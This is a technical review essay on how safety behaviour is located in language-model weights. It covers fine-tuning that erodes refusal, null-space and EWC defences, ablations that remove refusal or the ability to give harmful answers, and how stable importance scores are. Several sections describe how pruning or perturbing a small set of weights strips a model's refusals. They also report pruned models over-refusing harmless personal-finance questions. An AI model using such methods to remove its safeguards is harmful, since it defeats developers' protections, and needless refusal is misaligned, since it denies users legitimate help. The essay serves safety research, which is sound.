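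For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at zero. The new task's loss is −a + 0.1ab. The old behaviour depends only on b, and its loss is 50b², which has a curvature of 100. At the start, changing b alone does not affect the new task's loss, so the gradient points entirely along a. Training raises a, and once a is positive, lowering b also reduces the new task's loss. After training for time t, a ≈ t and b ≈ −0.05t². The behaviour loss is about 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

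Curvature coupling is a fairly ordinary effect. As a model improves at the new task, parameter changes that didn't help at the start can become useful, and some of them hurt the old behaviour. A developer who checked only the first gradient would miss this effect.

### Whether a projection would stop the drift

In the two-parameter case, a projection prevents the drift, although Springer and colleagues describe the drift as "invisible to all existing defenses". They include null-space methods, which remove from each update the part that would disturb what the developer wants to keep. If the developer removes the b component from every update, b and the behaviour loss both stay at zero. The new task's loss reaches −2.00 at t = 2, compared with −2.05 without protection, a difference of under 3%. EWC with λ = 1 does nearly as well, holding the behaviour loss to about 0.0002.

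The claim that such defences fail therefore also requires that the sensitive directions move. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper, saying that drift is inevitable "unless projections are continuously updated". The directions do move in a simple case where the old behaviour depends on b − 0.05a² instead of b alone. At the start, a is zero and has no first-order effect on the behaviour, so its Fisher value is zero and only b looks worth protecting. As a grows, it starts to affect the behaviour. The table gives the behaviour loss at t = 2, with the new task's loss as before.

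| What the behaviour depends on | No protection | b frozen | Projection updated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| b − 0.05a² | 8.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| b + 0.05a² | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 0 |

Freezing b helps in the second case but doesn't solve the problem. In the third case, freezing b makes the problem much worse, because the drift in b would have offset the effect of a.

An appendix to the paper covers moving directions, but only for training without protection. It bounds how fast the sensitive directions can rotate and shows that the t² drift survives this rotation if the coupling is strong enough. It doesn't prove that a projection applied at every step would fail. If anything, the bound helps the defender, since a slightly outdated projection will still be nearly right.

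The last row of the table also shows a gap in the main proof. That case meets all three conditions, with the same γ as the first row, so the behaviour loss should grow as t⁴, but without protection it is almost zero. The proof subtracts an error term that grows as t³ from a gain that grows as t⁴, and for small t the error term can be larger. Such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a real network, so growth as t⁴ is still a reasonable expectation when the conditions hold, but Springer and colleagues go too far in calling it "inevitable".

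Four of the same researchers are more careful about defences in an abstract (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) that papers.cool lists under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. They describe conditions under which static first-order protection "can fail", but still present the three conditions as sufficient to guarantee degradation.

The main proof also requires a model that is already optimal for the behaviour, and real models can be far from optimal, as Mistral-7B was before the fine-tuning in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test. Springer and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough, but it amounts to assuming directly that the loss is at least as large as the quadratic formula implies, up to a cubic error. The result covers only an early period of fine-tuning, of unspecified length, so it doesn't establish where the behaviour ends up after a full run.

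### What happens in real models

Some evidence suggests that the relevant directions move. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked a version of Llama-3.1-8B during fine-tuning on ten synthetic harmful examples. The directions associated with refusal shifted steadily away from their original positions, and harmful requests activated them less and less. These are directions in the activations, though, and the training data were harmful. Guo and colleagues' finding about the late layers is more relevant to the theory because it concerns Fisher sensitivity and harmless data. They also found that safety training makes the model less sensitive overall, which seems at odds with the idea that safety occupies an unusually sharp region.

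*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) supports one part of the condition and undermines another. Gradients for safety examples lay mostly in a few directions, as low-rank sensitivity requires. But they conflicted with the gradients for ordinary tasks, whereas Springer and colleagues assume the two are nearly orthogonal at the start. If the gradients conflict from the first step, a simpler first-order account would explain the damage without curvature. The paper's practical conclusion, that a defence has to re-estimate the safety direction at each step, holds on either account.

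None of this explains why training on harmless data should push towards the sensitive directions. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, look for the cause in the model's training history. They hypothesize that large early training phases create dominant patterns of behaviour. This would help explain why safety training, which comes later and is smaller, erodes so easily.

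Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory experimentally. To check low-rank sensitivity, they computed gradients on 100 safe completions, compressed them with a random projection and calculated a separate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. The eigenvalues of a Fisher matrix measure sensitivity along its main directions, and in every layer a few were much larger than the rest. This result is suggestive, but it is partly a product of the method. If each completion supplies one gradient, as in the paper's definition, the matrix can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, however widely the behaviour is spread.

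They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, which ranged from dialogue summaries and school maths to bad medical advice and openly harmful answers. Another model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The ratings measure how readily a model gives harmful answers, which is again only a stand-in for values. LLaMA scored 1.11 before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning raised this to 1.38 with the maths problems, 3.65 with the medical advice and 4.51 with the harmful answers. Qwen was more fragile, and the same maths problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42.

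For each fine-tuned model, Springer and colleagues calculated an Overlap Score by putting the actual weight changes into the quadratic formula. Under full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the others. It did not clearly flag 100 instruction-following examples that earlier researchers had selected because they tend to damage safety, even though these raised LLaMA's rating to 3.70. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which make the original Fisher matrix less reliable.

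They present the score as a way to assess risk before anyone sees a safety failure, but calculating it requires the weight changes, so the developer has to fine-tune the model first. They also state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but their own results include two exceptions. LLaMA's harmfulness score was 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or maths, marginally below where it began, so damage at these settings was avoidable without any special defence.

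The experiments did not test the fourth-power law, which would require tracking the behaviour loss through the early steps of training and checking whether it grew sixteenfold when the time doubled. Curvature coupling was not measured either, because the calculation was considered too computationally demanding. That may be too pessimistic, since the theory needs only the product Hg, which standard software can compute without storing H. The t² drift is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause of lost refusals.

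### When protection can work

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues give another negative result in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. They prove that fine-tuning on a few examples must change the outputs on other inputs if the parameter changes that fit the new examples also affect those outputs. Keeping the changes small doesn't prevent this, so a defence must ensure that the changes that fit new examples don't affect the outputs it protects. The proof assumes a squared-error loss and training gentle enough that the network behaves almost linearly, and the guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows.

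Suppose a linear model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results, and the developer wants the output for the input (0.6, 0.8) to rise by 1. Gradient descent makes the smallest change that does this, which adds 0.6 to the first weight and 0.8 to the second. This also raises the output for another input, (1, 0), by 0.6. If the developer freezes the first weight instead, the second has to rise by 1.25, which is a larger change overall, but the output for (1, 0) stays the same. Importance scores for (1, 0) would have identified the first weight as the one to freeze, since the second has a score of zero.

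This worked because the new example's second input was not zero, so changing the free weight changed its output. If the new input had been (2, 0), the developer could not have changed its output without also changing the protected output, and no method can avoid that kind of conflict.

Protecting individual weights can also fail when protecting a combination of them would succeed. If the input to protect is (1, 1), both weights have the same score. Freezing both prevents learning, and freezing only one lets the protected output change. But changing the first weight by −5 and the second by +5 produces the desired rise of 1 and leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged. Finding this solution requires information about how the weights act together, which a diagonal score doesn't contain. In *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, Heckel (2021) proves that EWC can forget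 catastrophically for this reason even under otherwise ideal conditions. His alternative stores a compressed record of how the old outputs respond to all the parameters jointly. It provably prevents forgetting in linear models and in very wide networks, but it takes more memory.

Null-space methods can offer a stronger guarantee still. Let x be the input that an old example sends to a layer with weight matrix W. As *KUDA* (2026) sets out, if an update ΔW satisfies xΔW = 0, then

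x(W + ΔW) = xW

and the layer's output for that example stays the same. Apply the constraint to every layer. The first layer's output doesn't change, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on to the end of the network. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) states the result as a lemma: if every update at every step obeys the constraint in every layer, the network's outputs on the old examples don't change.

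This closes all the routes around a frozen weight, provided that the constraint also covers any added matrices and the developer freezes the remaining parameters. Curvature can't undermine it either, because the activations for the old examples never change, so the constraint stays valid however far the weights move. Springer and colleagues list two null-space methods among the defences that fail according to their theory. One is GuardSpace, from *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), which restricts LoRA updates so that activations on harmful prompts stay the same. The other, from *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), projects the gradient throughout training to protect general abilities while the model learns safety. To the extent that either method enforces its constraint exactly, the curvature argument doesn't apply to the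 examples that the constraint covers.

Exact enforcement is hard because a layer that takes 4,096 numbers as input has no free directions left once the old activations span all 4,096 dimensions. A language model produces an activation vector for each token, so 100 responses of 50 tokens supply 5,000 vectors, more than the 4,096 needed to span the space. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity* calls it unrealistic to expect an exact null space, and practical methods settle for directions in which the old activations are small. Some interference remains, and it distorts later estimates of which directions are free. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) limits this interference by also keeping the updates small, since the change in a layer's output can't exceed the size of the update times the strength of the old activations in the update's direction. Small updates help here because the developer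 has already chosen their direction.

The guarantee also covers only the old examples. A harmful request of a new kind may produce activations outside the span of the old examples' activations, and the model's response to it can then change freely. More varied examples in the identification set would cover more of the disposition, but each one that activates the network in a new way leaves less room for learning anything else.

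## What removing the highest-scoring weights shows

Ablation, or setting chosen weights to zero, directly tests whether a behaviour depends on those weights, which an importance score only estimates. But a behaviour can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with where it is located in the model, so an ablation result means little without controls.

### The controls an ablation needs

If a researcher deletes the 1% of weights that score highest for some behaviour and the behaviour stops, deleting any other 1% might have stopped it too. Deleting a random set of the same size tests this, but the test is weak if the score favours large weights, as SNIP and Wanda do, because deleting a large weight usually does more damage. A stricter control deletes random weights that match the chosen ones in size and in position in the network. The researcher can also keep the top-ranked weights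 and delete the next ones down. If that has the same effect, the behaviour depends on more weights than those in the chosen set.

Tests of unrelated abilities are also essential, because safety measures can misjudge a model that produces only gibberish. Such a model looks very safe on a measure of how useful its harmful answers are, but very unsafe on one that counts every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful.

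A method might be able to separate almost any ability from the rest of a network. Running the same procedure on another ability, such as recalling facts, helps show whether the separation reflects the behaviour being studied or the method itself.

### Early results on refusal

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in two versions of Llama-2-chat depended on less than 3% of the weights. Without those weights, the smaller model refused almost nothing, while its average accuracy on six language-understanding tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 before. Random guessing would score about 0.375, so the model may have lost up to two-fifths of its margin over guessing, which is a larger loss than "mostly maintaining utility" suggests.

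Wei and colleagues found the small set only after leaving out the weights that ordinary tasks also need. When they removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, including those that ordinary tasks need, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. They measured safety by checking for refusal phrases, so this counted as a complete loss of safety, but the model had lost nearly everything else as well. Evidently, the model needs many of the highest-scoring weights to write at all. Refusal and ordinary tasks shared more weights in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, than in the MLP layers.

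They also trained simple classifiers on the activations of single attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. For more than half of the heads, the classifier separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Removing the best of these heads still isolated refusal less well than removing individual weights, so a component can carry information about harm without causing the model to refuse.

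Other studies looked at units larger than single weights, such as attention heads and neurons. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) attributes refusal to individual heads by ablating them one at a time for a given request. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues report that intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of safety performance. Many of those neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness needed different activation patterns. A list of neurons therefore doesn't describe the disposition, because their effect depends on how strongly the rest of the network activates them.

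High scores don't always identify weights that a model needs in order to refuse. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), ablating the 50 top-ranked safety neurons in Qwen3-4B changed the wording of the responses but produced no harmful content. In one example about suicide, the refusal became firmer. The ranking also varied with the topic. The top-ranked neuron for safety in general was not among the top 500 for suicide prompts, although most of the other leading neurons appeared on both lists.

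*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's training affects how easily its refusals can be removed. The researchers fine-tuned four models with their own safety method, then used Wei and colleagues' procedure to ablate safety neurons. After ablation, the fine-tuned models kept refusing much more reliably than the originals, and they lost more accuracy on harmless tasks. The 3% figure therefore describes Llama-2-chat as its developers trained it, and there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere.

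### Disturbing weights instead of deleting them

Disturbing weights resembles fine-tuning more closely than deleting them does. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed weights by adding random noise. Their score, Expected Safety Impact, multiplies an estimate of how strongly an automatic judge's safety rating responds to changes in each weight by an estimate of how far that weight is likely to move.

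Adding noise to the highest-scoring 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B raised its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 15.3% to 59.1%. The same noise raised the rate to only 15.6% when applied to a random 1%, and to 37.6% when applied to the weights ranked highest by SNIP, the best of the rival scores. Qi and colleagues drew the random weights uniformly, without matching them for size or position, so some of the gap may come from choosing weights in sensitive parts of the network. The lead over SNIP is harder to explain this way, since SNIP also favours large weights.

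In Qwen2.5-14B before safety training, disturbing the 1% of weights ranked highest by Qi and colleagues' score raised the rate of harmful answers from 55.1% to 78.5%. Disturbing the weights ranked highest by rival scores barely changed the rate, so a developer relying on one of those scores might have concluded that no small set of weights mattered.

The location of the highest-scoring weights also differed between architectures. In ordinary models, they were mostly in the middle layers, especially in the matrices that determine what information attention passes on. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP modules, they were mostly in the MLP modules of late layers.

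### Removing the ability to give harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the most thoroughly controlled ablation study. They asked which weights a model needs to produce a harmful answer once something has bypassed its refusals. Producing such an answer is closer to an ability than to a value, so the study provides more evidence about whether weights can be specific to a behaviour at all than about where a good disposition is located.

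Their method starts from 412 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from a version of the same model whose refusals no longer worked. It gives each weight the score

I(w) = E[ w · ∂L/∂w ]

where L is low when the model gives the harmful answer a high probability. This is the SNIP score without the absolute value. Setting w to zero changes L by about −w · ∂L/∂w, so a negative score means that the harmful answer becomes less likely without the weight. If w is 2 and the gradient is −0.3, the score is −0.6 and deletion raises L by about 0.6. If the gradient is +0.3, deletion lowers L by the same amount, so the weight was holding the harmful answer back. SNIP would rank the two weights equally, while Orgad and colleagues consider only the first for removal.

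They then computed ordinary SNIP scores on 412 harmless instructions and answers, and spared the highest-scoring weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, they selected the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers, except any that were also in the top 0.07% for harmless ones. Across the three main models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B), the final sets contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion parameters.

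If that range holds for Llama, more than two-thirds of the weights that scored highest for harmful answers were also needed for harmless tasks. The final set is distinct from the weights for ordinary tasks partly because the method makes it so, but the method could not guarantee that removing that set would have any effect.

Removing the highest-scoring weights lowered Llama's average score from 0.55 to 0.04 on StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier that scores answers from 0 for a refusal or a harmless answer to 1 for a fully compliant harmful one. The test requests came from the same collection as the identification set, and the start of a compliant answer was already supplied. Removing weights identified using one kind of harm also reduced other kinds.

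The effect was weaker in the hardest main test, which used a different collection of requests and models whose refusals no longer worked. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. After the same intervention, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13, but Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. Under an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, the pruned Llama did slightly worse than the original when given 16 examples (0.245 against 0.218). "Sharply reduced" is fair for most conditions, but the remaining weights could still produce some harmful answers.

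The controls support the claim that these particular weights matter. Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights, matched to the chosen ones in size and in number per weight matrix, and both harmful answers and general abilities stayed almost unchanged. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers, but less than deleting the top ones. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models. So importance seems to decline gradually, at least in Llama, which would leave a developer with no obvious cutoff for choosing which weights to freeze.

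### What else changed

The pruned models kept most of their general abilities. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 68% to 64%, and its average score on a group of reasoning and language tests fell from 63% to 58%. The largest losses were in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused more often.

Standard benchmarks largely missed this problem, so the researchers wrote a separate test of harmless questions about personal finance. Llama refused 2.3% of them before the removal and 70.1% after. The Qwen models nearly always answered, but Qwen2.5-14B began 73.0% of its responses with an apology. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and the removed weights apparently matter both for refusing those requests and for answering harmless ones. This would be a serious defect in a value, since good judgement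 about harm includes knowing when caution is unnecessary.

Over-refusal doesn't fully explain the fall in harmful answers. When the models could not refuse, they often answered harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text, while their answers to trivia questions remained coherent.

Orgad and colleagues applied their method to the weights that support factual recall to check whether it could separate any ability from the rest. In all three models, removing these weights reduced harmful answers roughly in proportion to the loss of factual accuracy, so factual knowledge was not separable in the way that harmful generation was.

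Factual recall is a useful but imperfect control. StrongREJECT gives high scores only to answers with specific, relevant information, so a model that has forgotten facts will score lower even if it is just as willing to comply. Factual recall is also about as broad an ability as one could choose. Comparing harmful generation with a narrower ability, such as writing verse or giving cooking instructions, would better show whether it is unusually separable. The researchers acknowledge that other abilities may be separable too.

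### Producing harm and recognising it

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the pruned models could still recognize a harmful request and explain why it was harmful. They conclude that these abilities remained largely intact, which is right for harmful requests. Llama identified 99% of them before pruning and all of them afterwards, while Qwen2.5-14B's rate fell from 99% to 90%. But Llama also wrongly flagged 32% of harmless requests after pruning, up from 2%.

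The researchers had to supply the opening words of the explanations, because the pruned models otherwise refused almost every request to explain a harm. Another model then rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Llama's average fell from 4.6 to 4.2 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 5.0 to 3.9, whereas harmful generation nearly vanished in the corresponding test. Producing harm and recognising it therefore depend on different weights to a considerable degree.

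This shows that the model doesn't store "harm" as a single item in one place. A method could find every weight needed to produce harmful answers and still miss what the model uses to judge that they are harmful. A value such as avoiding harm presumably depends on that judgement.

### How training changes separability

The separation was much weaker in some models that had not gone through safety training. Orgad and colleagues varied how many weights they removed and recorded the largest reduction in harmful answers for a given loss of factual accuracy. With a loss of at most five percentage points, they cut harmful answers by 92.2% in the safety-trained Llama but only by 47.5% in the version without that training. The Qwen models complicate the comparison because their pretrained versions already refused many requests and were about as separable as the trained ones.

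OLMo-3 is an open model with published checkpoints from successive stages of training, which allow a more detailed view. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers achieved while factual accuracy fell by at most ten percentage points. The middle column gives results when the model could still refuse partway through an answer, and the last column gives results with refusal disabled, which the researchers tested only on the later checkpoints.

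| Checkpoint | Refusal still possible | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Further pretraining | 54.7% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, removing the highest-scoring weights seemed to work well, but mainly because it made the model refuse more. Without the refusals, most of the effect disappeared. Removal also began to greatly impair harmful generation itself, but only after preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour better answers over worse ones.

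Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training first installs a gate and later concentrates the weights on which harmful answers depend. Nobody has yet run a controlled experiment to separate the effect of preference optimisation from that of the additional training that came with it. Model size also seems to matter. Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful generation from other abilities in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They could in the 7-billion one, though with significant side effects, and they got the best results in the two largest models. If this trend continues, results from small models may understate how separable behaviours are in large ones.

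### Few weights, many layers

A small set of weights can still be spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues tried removing only the chosen weights within a run of consecutive layers. For harmful generation in Llama, the run had to cover half the network to match the full effect, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. But interfering with only five to seven consecutive layers had the full effect on refusal in all three models.

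Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, reach a different conclusion about harmful generation. In six small models, they replaced the activations for a harmful prompt with those for a similar harmless prompt, and found the strongest effects in the MLP modules of late layers. They measured only the next token after the prompt, so the result may reflect whether a model complies more than how it produces a whole harmful answer.

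Puzzlingly, they also report that replacing the complete state after the final layer moved the output further from the harmless output, when it should have reproduced that output exactly. They found no significant effects from very small groups of neurons and take this as evidence that a sparse set controls the behaviour, but it fits a distributed mechanism at least as well.

Studies also differ on where refusal is located in the network. Orgad and colleagues found the layers around the middle of the network or somewhat above, which roughly agrees with what Qi and colleagues found in ordinary models. *Perturbation Probing* lists 20 top safety neurons for Qwen3-4B, all in the last fifth of the network. These findings could all be correct because the models and methods differ, but a developer couldn't use a location from one study to protect another model.

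### Neurons tied to named values

A few studies look at values in the ordinary sense. Some use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) summarises the theory as defining ten broad life goals found across cultures. They include benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to), security, tradition, and power.

*Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) reports that less than 0.4% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are related to Schwartz's value dimensions. Editing more of these neurons led to higher scores for the corresponding values, and the researchers compared the effect with that of editing random neurons. This shows that the neurons can influence which values a model expresses, but not that the model needs them to express those values, because editing a component can change an output that normally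 depends on something else.

*Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) comes closer to testing necessity. It switched off neurons associated with particular Chinese social values in four models and measured how often each model supported each value. Support usually fell most for the targeted value, which is evidence that the values are partly separable. The effect was larger in Mistral than in LLaMA-3, and larger in Qwen2.5 than in InternLM3. Chinese examples were more effective than English ones for identifying the relevant neurons.

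These results make it less likely that only refusal can be localized. But survey scores and rates of support measure what a model endorses in its answers. A model could endorse benevolence in a questionnaire and still act against someone's interests during a task. The effect of language also suggests that the method may partly be finding neurons for discussing a value in particular words.

### Necessary weights and bottlenecks

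Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights they selected are necessary for harmful generation but not sufficient, since a model with every other weight set to zero doesn't work at all. No small part of a network could pass that test, so a more informative one is to change only the selected weights and see whether the behaviour appears.

Qi and colleagues trained only the top 1% of weights by their score in models that had received no explicit safety training. This lowered Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 41.2% to 7.4%, while training a random 1% lowered it only to 34.8%. The selected weights are therefore effective places to install refusal, but this doesn't establish that they contain everything the model uses to decide what to refuse.

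Suppose a model has a hundred weights that each recognise one kind of harmful request, and all of them send their signals through a single further weight, g, which triggers refusal. Each harmful request activates one recogniser, and the hundred kinds are equally common. Deleting g ends all refusals, while deleting one recogniser ends 1% of them. An ablation study would therefore score g a hundred times higher than any recogniser. Researchers might correctly report that refusal depends on g, but the distinctions between harmful and harmless requests depend on the other hundred weights. If a developer froze only g, later training could change all of those distinctions.

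Refusal in real models may partly resemble a bottleneck, since Orgad and colleagues had to interfere with only a few layers. But disabling a pure bottleneck would leave the model's recognition of harm intact, and one way of weakening refusal in Qwen2.5-14B cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 99% to 18%. A second way, which removed far fewer weights, cut it to 63%.

The two interventions had broadly similar effects on refusal itself, and Orgad and colleagues report that the corresponding sets of weights in Llama overlapped by only 0.02%. This figure is hard to interpret because one set was about 2,600 times larger than the other. If it is an IoU (the number of shared weights divided by the number in at least one set), the size difference alone limits it to about 0.04%, and roughly half of the smaller set could lie inside the larger one. The figure therefore does not establish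 that refusal has at least two almost separate sets of necessary weights, which would mean that finding one does not guarantee finding the other.

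## Whether scores from narrow examples find what generalizes

Developers can compute importance scores only from the examples they have. If a different set of harmful requests would have produced high scores for different weights, protecting the weights found with the first set may preserve refusal only for requests like those in that set.

### How well ten sets of examples agree

Li and colleagues tested whether different examples lead to the same parameters. They argue that a safety region should be a fixed property of the model, so even sets of examples about quite different harms should identify the same region, giving the selected parameter sets an overlap (IoU) of 1.

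The comparison covered four published methods. One scores individual weights with SNIP or Wanda. SafeNeuron measures how much removing each neuron changes the model's internal representation of a harmful request, and selects the neurons that rank highly across all requests. NLSR trains LoRA matrices to make a model much safer, compresses them, and selects the largest 20% of their entries. SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers.

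Li and colleagues assembled ten sets of examples for each method except SafeLayer. One was the set the method's inventors had used, and the other nine were samples of the same size from public collections of harmful requests. Each set mixed many kinds of harm. The table gives the range of results across three or four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For SNIP and Wanda, the range also covers selections from the top 1% to the top 9% of each weight matrix. The last column shows the overlap after the researchers removed parameters that also scored highly on harmless instructions.

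| Method | What it selects | Examples per set | Overlap of ten sets | Overlap without general-purpose parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA entries | 2,000 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The lowest figure, 0.01, comes from the LoRA entries in Mistral-7B, while the other two models had 0.39 and 0.45. It is hard to interpret because the two thin matrices affect the model only through their product, and different pairs can have the same product. For example, swapping two columns of one matrix and the matching two rows of the other moves many entries to new positions but leaves the product unchanged. Two training runs could therefore produce the same change to the model and still show little overlap.

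For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, the order in which Li and colleagues added the sets made a big difference. When they started with the inventors' set and added the nine samples one at a time, the last sample lowered the overlap (without general-purpose neurons) by only 3.3%, which looks like convergence. When they reversed the order, adding the inventors' set last lowered the overlap by 23.7%. The nine samples were almost identical in overall meaning, and the inventors' set differed slightly from them. A developer who checked for consistency by resampling a single collection would see stable results and miss the drop that a slightly different set can cause.

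SafeLayer gave a mixed result. Its first stage compares the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests, layer by layer. On all ten sets, the states for the two kinds of request began to separate in roughly the same middle layers. The second stage locates the exact boundaries. It multiplies all the parameters in a range of layers by a constant and counts how often the model then refuses harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The count should peak when the range ends at the last safety layer, but for Llama 3 the peaks fell at layers 13, 16 and 28 across three sets of questions.

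Li and colleagues also could not reproduce the original refusal count for Llama 2. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so some unreported detail of the original setup may explain the difference. Li and colleagues used a GPT-4 judge instead, which agreed closely with human labels.

### What chance and general-purpose weights would produce

Li and colleagues compare these figures with the ideal of 1, but the overlap expected by chance is just as relevant. If two selections each take a random fraction q of the weights, they share about q² of the weights and together cover 2q − q², so their expected overlap is q/(2 − q), or about 0.005 when q is 1%. Ten random selections of 1% would almost certainly have no weight in common, even in a matrix of 16.8 million weights. SNIP's overlap at this setting was 0.29 on Llama-2-7B, far above chance but also far below 1.

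An overlap across ten sets also understates how much the sets agree. If ten sets of 100 weights all share the same 70, and the other 30 in each set appear in no other, any two sets have an overlap of 70/130, or 0.54, but the overlap of all ten is 70/370, or 0.19.

If ten selections of equal size have an overlap of J, the core of weights common to all ten makes up between 10J/(9 + J) and 10J/(1 + 9J) of each selection. The share is lowest when every weight outside the core appears in nine of the selections, and highest when each appears in only one. SNIP's overlap of 0.29 is therefore compatible with a core of 31% to 80% of each selection, and Wanda's overlap of 0.57 at the same setting with a core of 60% to 93%. Li and colleagues describe the regions as "highly fragmented", which seems too strong for Wanda and may be too strong for SNIP.

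For protection, the union of the selections may matter more than their intersection. By the same arithmetic, the ten SNIP selections of 1% together contain at most 2.8% of the weights, and freezing all of them would probably be practical for a developer. The harder problem is that examples from a new source may add new weights to the union, as the inventors' set did for SafeNeuron.

IoU also treats a weight that just misses the cutoff the same as one at the bottom of the ranking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is narrow and suggest that a safety region might exist without a precise boundary. If the top 1% from one set of examples mostly fell within the top 3% from another, a developer could simply protect more weights. Comparing the full rankings would show whether this is so.

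Some of the overlap probably has little to do with refusal. SNIP and Wanda both give higher scores to large weights, which can score highly on almost any text, and Wanda also gives higher scores to weights attached to activations that are always large. The examples for both methods paired every request with a refusal, and refusals are worded much alike, so weights that help produce the usual phrases would turn up in every selection.

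When Li and colleagues removed the top 2% of weights for harmless instructions, SNIP's overlap on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.29 to 0.18, and Wanda's fell from 0.57 to 0.27. Overlap falls only if the removal takes a larger fraction of the shared weights than of the unique ones. In the example with 70 shared weights, removing half of the shared weights and half of the unique ones leaves the overlap at 0.19, while removing 35 shared weights and no unique ones lowers it to 0.10. So the general-purpose weights seem to have been concentrated among the weights that the selections shared.

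The remaining overlap is far above chance, but it may still include general-purpose weights. Li and colleagues identified such weights from a single set of harmless instructions, and another set might well have identified others.

They also built sets that each covered a single kind of harm, to test whether sets with more similar requests produce more similar selections. The correlation between similarity of meaning and overlap was 0.51 to 0.77 with SNIP and Wanda, but only 0.12 to 0.28 with SafeNeuron. The SNIP and Wanda figures come from five kinds of harm, which give only ten pairs of sets. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B, the p-values were 0.10 to 0.13, so that result could easily be due to chance. Wanda's correlations were stronger and had p-values of 0.01, although the pairs aren't independent, because each set appears in four of them.

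Taken at face value, the correlations suggest that SNIP and Wanda select weights partly for their relevance to a request's topic. SafeNeuron requires a neuron to rank highly across many requests, which may filter out some topic-specific neurons, but probably not if all the requests share a topic.

Sampling noise could also explain part of the disagreement. The SNIP and Wanda sets had only 128 examples each, as in the original method. When Orgad and colleagues scored weights on harmless instructions, they found that 412 examples worked better than 128, and that larger samples brought no meaningful improvement.

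### Why removal can transfer when the selected weights differ

A result from Orgad and colleagues seems to conflict with this one. They sorted harmful requests into kinds, such as malware, hate speech and privacy violations. For each pair of kinds, they identified weights using the first and tested how removing those weights affected the second. They excluded requests that belonged to both kinds, such as a request for malware that steals personal data when the pair was malware and privacy violations.

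Removing the weights found using one kind of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of other kinds, for almost all pairs of harms. This held even when refusal was disabled and the model was given the start of a compliant answer. The weights selected for different harms also consistently overlapped more with each other than with those selected for trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero. Large weights common to all the selections would have raised both overlaps, so they can't fully explain the difference.

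Li and colleagues looked for weights that support refusing, while Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that support giving harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues also removed at most about 0.001% of the weights, while Li and colleagues selected at least 1%. This difference in size doesn't obviously explain why their results differ, because SNIP's overlap fell as the selections got smaller, from 0.42 at 9% to 0.29 at 1% on Llama-2-7B.

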